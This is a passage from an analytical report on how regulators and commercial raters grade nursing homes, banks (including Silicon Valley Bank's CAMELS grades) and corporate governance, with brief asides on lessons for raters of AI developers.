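Landlords have also challenged their grades. Inclusion Housing, which houses vulnerable adults, went to the High Court in 2020 to challenge a judgement that had failed it on governance and viability, which it called "legally flawed" and "irrational". Inside Housing's *Liverpool landlord handed top consumer grade* reports that the regulator has raised Inclusion from G3/V3 to G2/V2, crediting improvements made since the 2019 judgement. The regulator still wants it to improve some governance arrangements.

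## US nursing homes: star ratings from inspections, staffing and outcomes

American nursing homes get both separate ratings and an overall one, whereas English landlords get only separate grades. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older, disabled and poor Americans, has given homes one to five stars since December 2008. It rates health inspections, staffing and quality measures separately, then combines these into an overall rating. Its Care Compare website shows all four ratings, so anyone can compare the overall rating with the three that go into it.

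None of the three components measures governance alone. Inspectors review a home's administration and policies, but they also look for residents who have been harmed. Staffing is structure in Donabedian's sense. Most of the quality measures are outcomes, though a few, such as the share of residents on antipsychotic drugs, concern how staff treat residents. The components differ mainly in who supplies the evidence, so this case is more relevant to separating ratings by source than to separating governance from performance.

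### Where the stars come from

CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) explains the rating method. A team of inspectors arrives unannounced about once a year and stays for several days. Each deficiency the team finds adds points to the home's score, ranging from 4 points for an isolated problem that could cause more than minimal harm, to 150 or more for a widespread and immediate danger. CMS also adds points from complaint investigations, and a lower total is better.

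CMS then ranks homes within each state, because states inspect differently. The best 10% get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are divided evenly between two, three and four. According to CMS's *State-Level Health Inspection Cut Point Table* (2026), a home with a score of 60 in August 2026 would get five stars in New Mexico and one in Alabama. New Mexico's inspectors may be stricter or its homes may be worse, but ranking within states corrects for the whole difference as if it were all strictness. Because these percentages are fixed, inspection stars also can't show the whole industry improving. Nuclear plant ratings have the opposite problem, since nearly everything is rated Green.

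The staffing rating adds up points for six measures, three of nursing hours per resident and three of staff turnover. The quality rating used 15 measures in the 2023 guide. Homes supplied the data for ten of these through the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment that staff fill in for each resident. Data for the other five, which include hospital admissions and emergency visits, came from Medicare claims. CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2017) dates the first claims-based measures to July 2016.

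### One home through the combination rule

To calculate a home's overall rating, CMS starts with its inspection rating. It adds a star if the home has five stars for staffing and subtracts a star if it has one star for staffing. It then does the same for the quality measures. The overall rating must stay between one and five stars, and a home with one star for inspections can gain only one star from the other two ratings.

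Take an imaginary home in Ohio. At its latest inspection it had one isolated deficiency that harmed a resident (20 points), two patterns of potential harm (8 points each) and three isolated problems (4 points each), for a total of 48. The inspection before that produced 36 points. Since July 2025 the latest inspection has counted for 75% and the earlier one for 25%:

(0.75 × 48) + (0.25 × 36) = 45

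In Ohio that is three stars. The home scores 335 out of 380 on staffing, enough for five stars. It has 1,450 out of 2,300 points on the quality measures, which earns four stars by the thresholds in the 2023 guide. Its overall rating is 3 + 1 (staffing) + 0 (quality measures) = 4 stars.

Suppose the home is among the worst fifth nationally for falls with major injury, which earns it only 20 points on that measure. If staff leave enough falls out of their assessments to put it among the best fifth, it gets 100 points. Its quality score rises to 1,530, just past the five-star threshold of 1,523. Its overall rating then rises to five stars, even though its inspection results are still middling and residents fall as often as before.

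Other combinations give odder results.

| Inspections | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

A family that sees only an overall rating of three stars can't tell whether a home has excellent inspection results and very few nurses or is decent all round. The homes in the fifth and sixth rows differ by one inspection star but two overall stars, because the limit on upgrades applies only to the home with the lower inspection rating. In the last two rows, staffing doesn't affect the overall rating, because a badly staffed home already at the bottom of the scale can't lose a star at the second step and still gains one at the third.

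CMS limits upgrades for one-star homes so that staffing and quality measures don't "significantly outweigh" what trained inspectors found on site. It tightened the rule in July 2022, when four stars for staffing stopped earning an extra star. But a home cited for abuse that harmed a resident can still reach four stars overall, because CMS caps the home's inspection rating at two stars and lets the other ratings add two more. Care Compare puts a warning icon beside such a home, and the icon is more useful than the four stars.

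Inspection findings also have gaps. Advisory Board's *CMS' nursing home ratings offer 'a badly distorted picture' of care* (2021) summarises one *New York Times* investigation of the ratings. Another from the same year, quoted by PNHP, a doctors' group, found at least 2,700 dangerous incidents that the ratings left out. Inspectors in Pennsylvania had complained of being told to be "kinder and gentler" with homes. CMS doesn't count a citation in the ratings while a home is disputing it, though it has displayed disputed citations since January 2023. A rating based on outside inspection therefore still depends on how free inspectors are to record what they see.

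### Signs of inflation

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) argue in *Winning at All Costs* that homes inflated their self-reported measures, making the ratings misleading. They studied 1,219 homes in California from 2009 to 2013, when both the staffing and quality stars were based on self-reported data. They compared the ratings with the homes' finances and with complaints to the state health department.

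Part of their analysis compared complaints against homes that had the same inspection results but different overall ratings. These ratings differed only because of stars based on the homes' own reports. If those stars reflected better care, one would expect homes with more of them to receive fewer complaints from residents and families.

To estimate how many homes were inflating their ratings, the researchers first identified a group that showed no sign of it, according to NIHCM (2017), a health research foundation. They used that group to model the highest rating each remaining home could plausibly earn, and flagged any home rated above its predicted maximum. This is a reasonable way to find suspects, but it can flag a home that is unusually good and miss one that inflates its rating without passing its predicted maximum. The number of flagged homes could therefore be too high or too low.

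*Five star ratings for sub par service*, an earlier Brookings paper by the same researchers, found that the number of homes with high scores in the self-reported domains kept rising. The trend alone doesn't prove that homes inflated their scores, and inspection stars can't be used to check because CMS fixes how many homes get each number of stars.

Better evidence comes from measures that can be checked against a second record. In 2021 the health department's inspector general reported that the homes' own assessments might not accurately show how many residents received antipsychotics, which homes can misuse to sedate people. The antipsychotic measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, so a home can improve its score by recording the diagnosis in people who don't have it. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced that the agency would add insurance claims to the measure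 and use them to check the diagnoses. The national rate of antipsychotic use on this measure rose from 14.64% to 16.98%.

Part of that rise reflects the old measure's seven-day window rather than concealment, because a home could report honestly and still miss a prescription that fell outside the window. Even so, a sixth is a large correction to a measure that families had been reading for years.

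*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* examines falls and pressure ulcers, which raise the same difficulty. The assessment instructions list fractures, dislocations and serious head injuries as major injuries, which leaves little room for judgment. A resident with a broken hip will normally go to hospital, so a rater could compare the hospital's bills with the home's assessments. Milder pressure ulcers are harder to verify because they may never produce a bill.

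CMS now also audits schizophrenia coding. A home that fails gets one star for quality measures for six months, which usually lowers its overall rating by one star, or by two if it previously had five stars for quality. A home that admits the miscoding before the audit starts may get a lighter penalty. English landlords that refer themselves get no such protection, so the American rule probably gives homes a stronger reason to admit problems, but only once they know an audit is coming.

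### Payroll records instead of staffing reports

Nursing homes used to report their staffing around the time of an inspection, so a home that brought in extra nurses for those weeks could have looked well staffed all year. Homes must now submit payroll-based data every quarter, covering the hours each employee and agency worker worked each day. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly lack this kind of check when they grade AI developers from what the companies disclose.

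Daily records also let CMS measure weekend staffing and turnover, which a periodic report would miss. Both have been part of the staffing rating since July 2022. CMS counts a worker as gone after 60 consecutive days without work, rather than asking homes when people left. This applies the same definition to every home and removes one way for homes to make their turnover look lower.

Homes still submit the data, so CMS has added penalties. A home gets one star for staffing if it misses the deadline, if it goes four or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse, or if auditors find that the hours it reported don't match its records. CMS also discards implausible figures, such as more than 12 hours of nursing per resident per day. Data can mislead even when a home reports honestly. If a home gives its employees new ID numbers, for example, its entire staff will appear to have left at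 once.

Missing data needed a separate fix. When a home lacked valid turnover figures because of an earlier bad quarter, CMS used to scale up its remaining points. Suppose a home had 200 of the 250 points available for nursing hours:

200 × (380 ÷ 250) = 304

That score gives the home four stars. If it had reported its turnover and scored the minimum of 20 points, it would have had 220 points and three stars, so the missing data gained it a star. CMS announced that from April 2024 a home that submits no data or wrong data would get the minimum turnover score, so this home would have 220 points whether or not it reported its turnover.

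### Allowing for different residents

A home that takes very frail people needs more nurses, and more of its residents will probably decline even if its care is excellent. CMS uses risk adjustment to try to remove the effect of residents' frailty before it compares homes.

To rate staffing, CMS divides the nursing hours a home provides by the hours its residents are expected to need, then multiplies by the national average. The expected hours come from a study that timed nurses and aides at work. Residents in the most demanding group received about 6.2 hours of care a day, and those in one of the least demanding groups received about two. Suppose the national average is 3.4 hours per resident per day and two homes each provide 3.8. If the first home's residents are frail and expected to need 4.0 hours, its adjusted figure is 3.8 ÷ 4.0 × 3.4 = 3.23, which earns 30 points out of 100. If the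 second home's residents are expected to need only 3.0 hours, its adjusted figure is 4.31, which earns 80 points.

CMS adjusts the quality measures for residents' health less consistently. In the 2023 guide, it adjusted all five claims-based measures but only four of the ten based on homes' assessments. The measure of falls with major injury was not adjusted. A home that specialises in people who are unsteady on their feet could therefore lose points for admitting them, and has some reason to turn them away.

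The adjustment also relies on assessments that the home wrote. Describing residents as frailer can excuse poor outcomes, but it also raises the number of nurses the home is expected to have. This may limit exaggeration a little, but it is not a reliable safeguard, because a home could exaggerate a condition that affects only one of the two calculations.

CMS also adjusts measures for small homes. If a home has fewer than 20 residents or stays to count for a measure, CMS adds enough imaginary ones at the state average rate to reach 20. For example, if three of a home's 12 residents have had a urinary infection (25%) and the state average is 5%, CMS adds eight imaginary residents at the 5% rate, which gives (3 + 0.4) ÷ 20, or 17%. This avoids the jumps seen in FMCSA's trucking scores, where one extra violation can move a tiny firm from no score to the priority list, but it can make small homes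 look closer to average than they are.

### Do the stars predict anything, and do families use them?

Testing whether the overall stars predict hospital admissions is partly circular, because admissions count towards the quality rating. The staffing stars allow a less circular test. CMS cites research linking more nursing hours to better care, and higher turnover to worse care. These are associations, and well-run homes may be better at both hiring nurses and looking after people. But they suggest that Donabedian's doubts about structural measures apply less to staffing than to an organisation chart, because nurses affect outcomes more directly.

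In California, a nursing home one standard deviation better than average in quality has a death rate about 2% lower over 90 days, after adjustment for residents' health. Families respond only weakly to such differences, even after accounting for good homes' ability to choose whom they admit. People who chose a home after the star ratings began responded more to quality than earlier residents did, as did those who were younger, highly educated or free of dementia. The ratings may therefore have helped, although other things changed over the same period. They seem to have helped least the people who most need someone to check on them.

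Families' weak response to the ratings is partly sensible. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* cautions that a nearby home may be a better choice than a higher-rated one far away, because visits improve both a resident's life and their care. It recommends using the stars to decide what to ask about.

It is harder to tell whether homes improve care or only their scores. CMS's policy is to raise the quality thresholds every six months by half of the average improvement in scores. If the average score rises by 60 points, the thresholds rise by 30, so a home with the average gain moves up only 30 points relative to them. This gives homes a continuing reason to improve, but the thresholds rise by the same amount whether the higher scores come from better care or better paperwork. A home whose care and record-keeping have not changed can therefore lose a star because other homes improved their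 paperwork.

CMS has applied the policy irregularly. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit homes, explains that CMS suspended it because of the pandemic and that later scores didn't always justify raising the thresholds. CMS raised them again in July 2026, based on the improvement in scores since January 2025. AHCA/NCAL, the main trade association, warned members in *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026) that some would need higher scores to keep the same stars. CMS also changes the measures themselves, and LeadingAge New York's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Technical Users' Guide Effective January 2025* (2024) describes changes to four at once. A long trend in quality stars therefore means little unless someone recalculates the older years.

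### Changes in 2025 and 2026

CMS used to base the inspection rating on a home's last three regular inspections. In July 2025 it dropped the oldest of the three, because inspections had fallen so far behind that some ratings still included ones more than 45 months old. Inspectors had stopped regular visits for over a year during the pandemic, and their federal budget had been flat since 2015 while complaint investigations rose by more than 20%. About 80% of homes kept the same inspection rating after the change.

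The latest inspection now counts for three-quarters of the inspection score, up from half. This makes the stars more current but also more volatile, because a home's rating depends more on one team's visit. CMS (2025) then had to temporarily freeze inspection stars as they stood on 30 July 2025, which undid some of the gain in timeliness.

Since July 2025, Care Compare has also shown average ratings for chains of homes under common ownership. Owners often decide budgets and staffing, so these averages may be the closest thing on the site to a governance rating, though they add no new evidence about governance. A chain's good average can also hide a very poor home.

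CMS began using the new antipsychotic measure in January 2026 and had to correct it within months. According to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* (2026), CMS had failed to exclude some residents with a history of schizophrenia. The error had little effect on ratings, but it suggests that outside data also needs checking.

The biggest change is that a home's overall rating now helps determine how thoroughly it is inspected, which affects the evidence behind the rating. Since September 2026 some homes have qualified for a lighter inspection. PALTmed (2026), a medical society for long-term care, reports that the lighter inspection covers every required area but takes roughly half the time, with fewer inspectors and a smaller sample of residents. To qualify, a home needs five stars overall, at least three for staffing and an inspection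 score in the better half of its state. CMS (2026) also requires no citations for harm in the last inspection cycle and no recent change of ownership, and expected about 12% of homes to qualify at first. CMS revised its instructions to inspectors, *Nursing Home Risk-Based Survey National Implementation* (2026), on 29 September.

The imaginary Ohio home would not qualify for a reduced inspection, because an inspector found that it had harmed a resident. But a home with three inspection stars and no such finding could qualify if it ranked in the better half of its state and had five stars for both staffing and quality. Its self-reported results could therefore help make it eligible, reducing the outside scrutiny that might have shown those results to be inaccurate. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant's good reputation reduced scrutiny in a similar way. CMS has some protection against this, since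 it checks eligibility every quarter and every home still gets an inspection at least every 15 months. It could add more by giving a random share of the qualifying homes the full inspection anyway and comparing the findings from the two kinds of inspection.

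## US banks: confidential grades for management and financial strength

CMS publishes nursing home ratings for families to use. US bank regulators also give separate grades, including one for management, but show each bank's grades only to that bank. Outsiders therefore rarely learn whether a management grade gave useful warning. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is an exception because the Federal Reserve published the bank's grades after it failed in March 2023.

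### CAMELS

Regulators grade more than 8,500 banks and credit unions under a system called CAMELS, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The name stands for its six components:

- **Capital adequacy** is whether the bank could absorb unexpected losses.
- **Asset quality** is how likely borrowers are to repay its loans and other investments.
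- **Management** covers the board's oversight, internal controls, audits and risk monitoring.
- **Earnings** covers the level and reliability of its profits.
- **Liquidity** is whether it could pay depositors who want their money back.
- **Sensitivity to market risk** is how much a change in interest rates or prices could hurt it.

Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5, then give a composite grade on the same scale. The management grade is close to a governance rating. It often reflects findings from specialist reviews of areas such as consumer protection, money laundering and computer systems, so it can fall for reasons that have little to do with the bank's finances. The other five grades are closer to performance ratings, though examiners also consider how well managers handle each risk.

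Under rules in force since 1996, examiners must give Management "special consideration" when they assign the composite, which is not an average of the component grades. Regulators analysed the grades from 2000 to 2025 for a proposal in the Federal Register (2026), and their results suggest Management has had more influence on the composite than any other component, especially in recent years.

A bank needs a 1 or 2 for both Management and the composite to be "well managed", a legal status that lets its parent company make some acquisitions without asking permission. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026), the grades can also affect merger approvals and new branches.

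### Three grades and no composite

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) adopted a different system in 2018 for the parent companies of large banks, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed grades each company on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and gives no composite grade. The two passing grades are Broadly Meets Expectations and Conditionally Meets Expectations. Deficient-1 means weaknesses put the company's ability to stay sound in difficult conditions at significant risk, and Deficient-2 means they already threaten that ability.

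The Fed asked whether to add a composite grade, and no commenter supported the idea and several opposed it (Federal Register, 2025). But the Fed already uses the three grades to decide whether a parent company is "well managed", which amounts to a pass-or-fail composite. Until January 2026, a single Deficient grade meant failure, so strong capital couldn't offset weak governance.

The three grades also overlap. The capital grade covers both how much capital a firm has and how it plans for future needs, and the liquidity grade covers risk management too.

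### Silicon Valley Bank's grades

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

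On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise $2 billion. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March, when the state regulator closed the bank.

SVB's CAMELS grades were identical in all five annual ratings from 2017 to May 2021 (Federal Reserve, 2023).

| Component | 2017 to May 2021 | August 2022 |
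|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 | 2 |
| Asset quality | 2 | 2 |
| Management | 2 | 3 |
| Earnings | 2 | 2 |
| Liquidity | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 2 | 2 |
| Composite | 2 | 3 |

Management was the only component with a failing grade. On the same day, 17 August 2022, SVB's parent received Deficient-1 for governance and controls but passed on capital and liquidity. The bank failed almost seven months later.

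SVB's grade for sensitivity to market risk, which should have reflected its losses on bonds, was still a 2 when the bank failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, SVB's parent had breached its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing the assumptions in its model. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that staff were planning to lower the market-risk grade in January 2023. The liquidity grade was arguably less accurate, since SVB had the top grade until seven months before a run destroyed it.

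The governance grade therefore signalled a problem that the financial grades did not. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, by contrast, both the indicators and the inspection of management practices had been favourable. But SVB is one bank, and it is in the news because it failed. A fair test would also count the banks that received the same governance grade and survived.

### A late warning and a slow response

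Federal Reserve staff considered lowering the governance grade of SVB's parent to Deficient-1 in the autumn of 2021, after an examination found weaknesses in how it managed liquidity. They decided they didn't have enough evidence, partly because a previous team of examiners had graded it satisfactory only months before. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that they received a waiver to postpone the rating while they gathered more. The downgrade came about nine months later.

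In interviews for the review, staff described pressure to meet a higher standard of proof and to reduce the burden on banks. Judgments about governance are probably especially vulnerable, because examiners can't point to a number that has crossed a threshold.

Supervisors acted slowly on what they found. In a letter of 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve (2022) told SVB to fix its board oversight and risk management by 31 August. Both findings were still open when the bank failed. A Deficient-1 rating also created a presumption that the Fed would take enforcement action, so staff began drafting an informal agreement with the firm. They delayed it while considering whether upcoming examinations should inform it, and it was still a draft in March 2023.

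On 1 December 2022 the examiners sent senior officials a memo warning that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. By then the supervisors had given SVB a failing governance grade and correctly identified its main danger, but no agreement required the bank to address it.

### Did governance distract the examiners?

SVB and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve lists 20 of them under governance and controls, and about 15 of those concern computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Six findings concern liquidity. Only one concerns interest-rate risk. Examiners didn't raise it until 15 November 2022, when they wrote in a letter that the bank's interest-rate modelling was unreliable. The Federal Reserve (2023) later released the letter.

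The number of open findings is a crude measure of attention, because computer problems can take years to fix. But the inspector general also concluded that examiners should have examined the effect of rising rates much more closely, and that supervisors of large banks tend to focus on risk management and its processes. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) was harsher, comparing this style of supervision to management consulting.

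In 2022 the Fed's staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large firms "Strong" and called its plans for SVB effective. Those plans had the same priorities: risk management, the board and internal audit.

The governance grade was right about SVB, but examiners' work on governance may have left them too little time to review the bank's bonds. Giving separate grades doesn't ensure that examiners put enough effort into each one. The inspector general recommended guidance requiring them to assess both forward-looking risks and the relevant financial figures.

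### Are governance grades too harsh?

Banks have long complained that Management grades are subjective and penalize financially sound institutions for faults in paperwork. The NRC abandoned its management grades for nuclear plants partly because of similar complaints. Defenders of the bank grades reply that governance weakens before losses appear, and that a governance grade is the main way to assess new risks that nobody can yet quantify.

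The Fed's figures give the critics some support. In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of 36 large firms were not rated "well managed". Yet in the second quarter, the firms without that rating had capital ratios about 3 percentage points higher, on average, than the firms with it. The Fed sees this as a sign that the ratings don't match firms' financial condition.

One commenter objected that Congress requires separate tests of whether a firm is well managed and well capitalised, because capital doesn't show that managers are competent. That seems right. SVB's parent had the top grade for capital, and a governance grade that always agreed with the capital ratio would add no information. Still, failing nearly half of all large firms is hard to justify unless many of them are in danger. Capital ratios can't show whether they are. Later losses could, but the system began only in 2018, and the one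 recession since then came with exceptional government support.

The evidence is better for bank ratings as a whole. Regulators cite Correia and colleagues (2025), who found that the ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet measures alone. That result doesn't show how much the Management grade contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to compare banks with similar finances and similar grades on the other five components but different Management grades, then see which ones failed or lost money. Outsiders can't run that comparison because the grades are confidential.

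Even with the data, the test would be difficult because a downgrade changes what a bank does. Among firms that lost "well managed" status, average asset growth fell from about 3.5% in the year before to 1.1% in the year after, though the Fed warns that other problems may have contributed to this slowdown. If a poor grade leads a bank to grow more cautiously or fix its controls, the grade may prevent the failure it predicted and then look like a false alarm.

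### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

On 5 November 2025 the Fed voted six to one to relax the "well managed" test (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Since January 2026 a parent company has been able to pass with one Deficient-1 if its other two grades are passes. The Fed also dropped the presumption that a Deficient-1 leads to enforcement action and now decides case by case. It estimated that three to seven of the 36 firms would gain "well managed" status.

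Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had overseen the SVB review, cast the dissenting vote. FindKnowDo's *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions* quotes his warning that the change would "weaken large bank oversight". The Fed mainly argued that, in its experience since 2018, firms with a single Deficient-1 generally have the strength to withstand stress. SVB's parent, which had a single Deficient-1, was an exception.

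As several commenters pointed out, SVB's parent would have passed the new test on its own grades, but the law also requires each of its banks to be well managed. SVB's 3 for Management would not have met that requirement, so the CAMELS grade would still have been a safeguard.

Regulators now propose to weaken the Management grade too. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates the US bank regulators, proposed to end the "special consideration" for Management. Examiners would generally give a 3 or worse only if poor risk management created a material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets and serious breaches of the law. They would also stop considering a bank's plans for replacing senior managers and its responsiveness to auditors and supervisors. *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*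 (Alix, 2026) reports worries that banks could become less able to handle events such as a chief executive's sudden departure.

The council also asked whether a failing Management grade should be rare, and need extra justification, when every other component is satisfactory. SVB was in this position in August 2022. Its examiners had already spent months gathering support for a downgrade, and such a rule would have required them to gather more. Supporters could reply that a stronger focus on financial risk might have led examiners to lower the market-risk grade earlier, but the existing rules already allowed them to do that.

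The council accepts that banks might neglect practices that no longer affect their grades, and might fix some problems too late. It expects both effects to be modest. The comment period closed on 17 August 2026.

### Why the grades are secret

Regulators disclose CAMELS grades only to a bank's directors and senior managers. The Federal Reserve's rules make such material confidential, and its *Silicon Valley Bank Review* describes the release of SVB's documents as an exception in the public interest.

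The best-known argument for secrecy is the risk of a run. A bank pays depositors in full until it runs out of cash, so those who leave first lose nothing. If a regulator published a poor grade, even depositors who thought the bank was sound would have reason to withdraw in case others did. SVB's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the day after it announced a much smaller loss. If its Deficient-1 rating had been made public in August 2022, the run might simply have started seven months earlier.

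Publishing the grades from the beginning might have made depositors more careful in general, but it would probably have made SVB's depositors less careful, because until August 2022 they would have seen a 2 for market risk and a 1 for liquidity.

The other main argument for secrecy is that bank staff may speak more freely and hand over internal analysis more readily if they don't expect it to become public. Secrecy should also let examiners lower a grade without fear of causing a run, though SVB's examiners still took nine months to do so.

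Secrecy causes problems beyond making the grades hard to test. For example, the inspector general found that officials left SVB's chief executive on the San Francisco Fed's board because removing him might have signalled that his bank was in trouble, according to ABA Banking Journal.

The argument about runs is much weaker for a company that isn't a bank. An AI developer's customers might leave after a poor safety grade, and investors might refuse it new money, but customers don't lose their savings by being slow to leave. The damage would normally take weeks or months, which gives the company time to respond. English housing associations also depend on borrowed money, but their regulator publishes their grades. The associations' bondholders can sell after a downgrade, but they can't normally all demand repayment at once.

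The argument that secrecy encourages candour also applies beyond banking, particularly to a rater that depends on voluntary access, as METR did at OpenAI. A regulator that can compel evidence has less need to offer secrecy, though it still benefits when companies report problems early. Either could publish the grade while keeping interviews and internal documents confidential.

Some findings should also stay private until they are fixed, because publishing the details would help attackers. SVB's open findings, for example, included weak controls on who could access its computer systems. Publishing the flaws in an AI developer's protection of its model weights would create the same danger. A rater could withhold those details and still publish a low grade for security, although thieves might use even the grade to choose which developer to target first.

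## Commercial ratings of corporate governance and ESG

Unlike bank examiners, commercial raters can't demand a company's internal records. They work largely from public filings and surveys, and they sell the results. But researchers can see their grades and compare them with what later happened to the companies.

The governance ratings business grew quickly after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) reports that the largest rater, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), sold for $40 million in 2002. Five years later RiskMetrics, a financial risk company, bought it for about $550 million. ISS claimed that its ratings could have helped some investors avoid the losses at Enron, and a competitor, The Corporate Library, claimed to have identified Enron's board as a problem beforehand.

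### How governance became a score

Daines and two colleagues at Stanford tested four ratings. Three measure corporate governance, and the fourth, from Audit Integrity, is designed mainly to detect signs of misleading accounts.

| Rating | Evidence | How the rater combines it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGQ (ISS) | 64 variables on boards, audits, pay, ownership and takeover defences | Weights them by their correlation with risk and past performance | Percentile within the industry |
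| GMI (GovernanceMetrics International) | Hundreds of questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "not disclosed" | Weights them by investor interest | 1 to 10 |
| TCL (The Corporate Library) | Boards, chief executives' pay, takeover defences and accounting concerns | Analysts' judgment | A to F |
| AGR (Audit Integrity) | Financial figures and some governance measures | Statistical model | 0 to 100 |

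Takeover defences are rules that help a board resist a buyer whom the shareholders might welcome, so raters use them to judge shareholder rights.

CGQ's weights came from a model fitted to past performance. Such a model will explain the past well whether or not it can predict anything, so its weights are not necessarily more reliable than weights chosen by a committee. ISS also kept changing the model. Companies rarely change their takeover defences, yet the correlation between ISS's 2005 and 2006 scores for these defences was only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for The Corporate Library's scores. Much of the change in ISS's scores was therefore probably due to ISS rather than the companies.

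### Who pays

ISS claimed more than 1,700 institutional clients, such as mutual funds and pension funds. The D&O Diary's *Governance Ratings* (2008) also names regulators, the financial press and insurers that cover directors against lawsuits as users. Anyone could look up CGQ scores on Yahoo! Finance, according to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which covers a later generation of raters, describes one business model in which investors pay for ratings and another in which companies pay to be rated. A rater paid by the companies it grades has a reason to be generous. Charging investors instead removes that reason, but a rater that also sells advice to companies can profit from giving poor grades, because worried companies may buy the advice.

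### Four ratings, little agreement

A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. CGQ and GMI had a correlation of 0.48. The correlations for the other five pairs ranged from about −0.01 to 0.08.

AGR measures something different, so its low correlations are understandable. TCL's are harder to explain, because The Corporate Library was supposedly grading the same thing as ISS and GMI. Its analysts avoided checklists, which explains some of the difference. The company also produced a "best practices" score that imitated the checklist approach, but left it out of its own grade. That score had correlations of 0.45 with CGQ and 0.32 with GMI. CGQ and GMI may therefore agree because they use similar checklists rather than because both are accurate.

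### What the ratings predicted

Daines and colleagues compared the ratings in force on 31 December 2005 with five outcomes, mostly from 2006 and 2007. They ran each test with and without controls for other information that might predict the outcome, such as a company's size or its previous results. In the table, "yes" means that companies with better ratings did better afterwards by more than chance would readily explain.

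| Later outcome | CGQ | GMI | TCL | AGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer corrections to published earnings | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fewer class-action lawsuits | No | Only with controls | Only without controls | Yes |
| Higher return on assets | No | No | Only without controls | Yes |
| Higher market value relative to assets | Weakly, only with controls | Only with controls | Only without controls | No |
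| Higher share returns, allowing for risk | No | No | Yes | Yes |

CGQ, the market leader and perhaps the best known of the four ratings, performed worst, although it did predict earnings corrections among the roughly 1,400 companies with full data and ratings from all four raters.

Even if a governance rating helps predict an outcome, it may add very little in practice. Of 1,489 companies with a GMI rating, 108 later had to correct their earnings. With only the control variables, the researchers' model flagged 98 companies as likely to do so, and 11 of them did. With the GMI rating added, it flagged 240 companies, and 28 of them did. The model with the rating correctly flagged 17 more companies but also produced 125 more false alarms. The share of flagged companies that later corrected their earnings rose only from 11% to 12%, compared with 7% of all the companies.

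The model with the rating was right 80% of the time about whether a company would correct its earnings. Predicting that no company would do so would have been right 93% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to GMI, since an investor may accept false alarms to avoid one bad company. But the researchers tested the model on the same companies they used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

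AGR was the partial exception. Companies in its lowest tenth had share returns about 0.86% a month lower than expected for their risk, or roughly 10% a year. Its top tenth did only slightly better than the companies in between, so AGR was mostly useful for identifying the worst. It relies mainly on financial results, which makes it closer to a performance rating than the other three are. Past results were also among the best predictors in GAO's trucking study.

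Earnings corrections are an imperfect test of governance because somebody has to find the mistake first. A company with very weak controls might never correct its accounts, just as an AI developer that doesn't search its records may report no incidents. Two years is also a short time for better governance to produce results. Daines and colleagues conclude that these ratings are an unreliable guide to improving governance, not that governance is unimportant.

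### The raters' case, and why people kept buying

Some evidence supported the ratings. An ISS white paper found that companies with high CGQ scores had better share returns and accounting results, and research sponsored by GMI linked its ratings to a lower cost of raising money from shareholders. Daines and colleagues point out that neither study tested whether ratings predict later results. The links may exist because successful companies find it easier to adopt the practices that raters like.

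They also expected raters to object that a better statistical model would show the ratings' value. They answered that raters should then publish that model and regularly report how well their ratings had predicted later results. This seems fair, especially for companies that sell advice on transparency. The 2010 journal version of *Rating the Ratings* again found that the ratings predicted too little to justify most of the raters' claims.

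Investors had better reasons to buy ratings than the marketing, though they may have believed that too. Collecting details of boards and executive pay for thousands of companies is expensive, and a rater sells them ready-made. A fund may also want proof that it took care, in case its clients sue.

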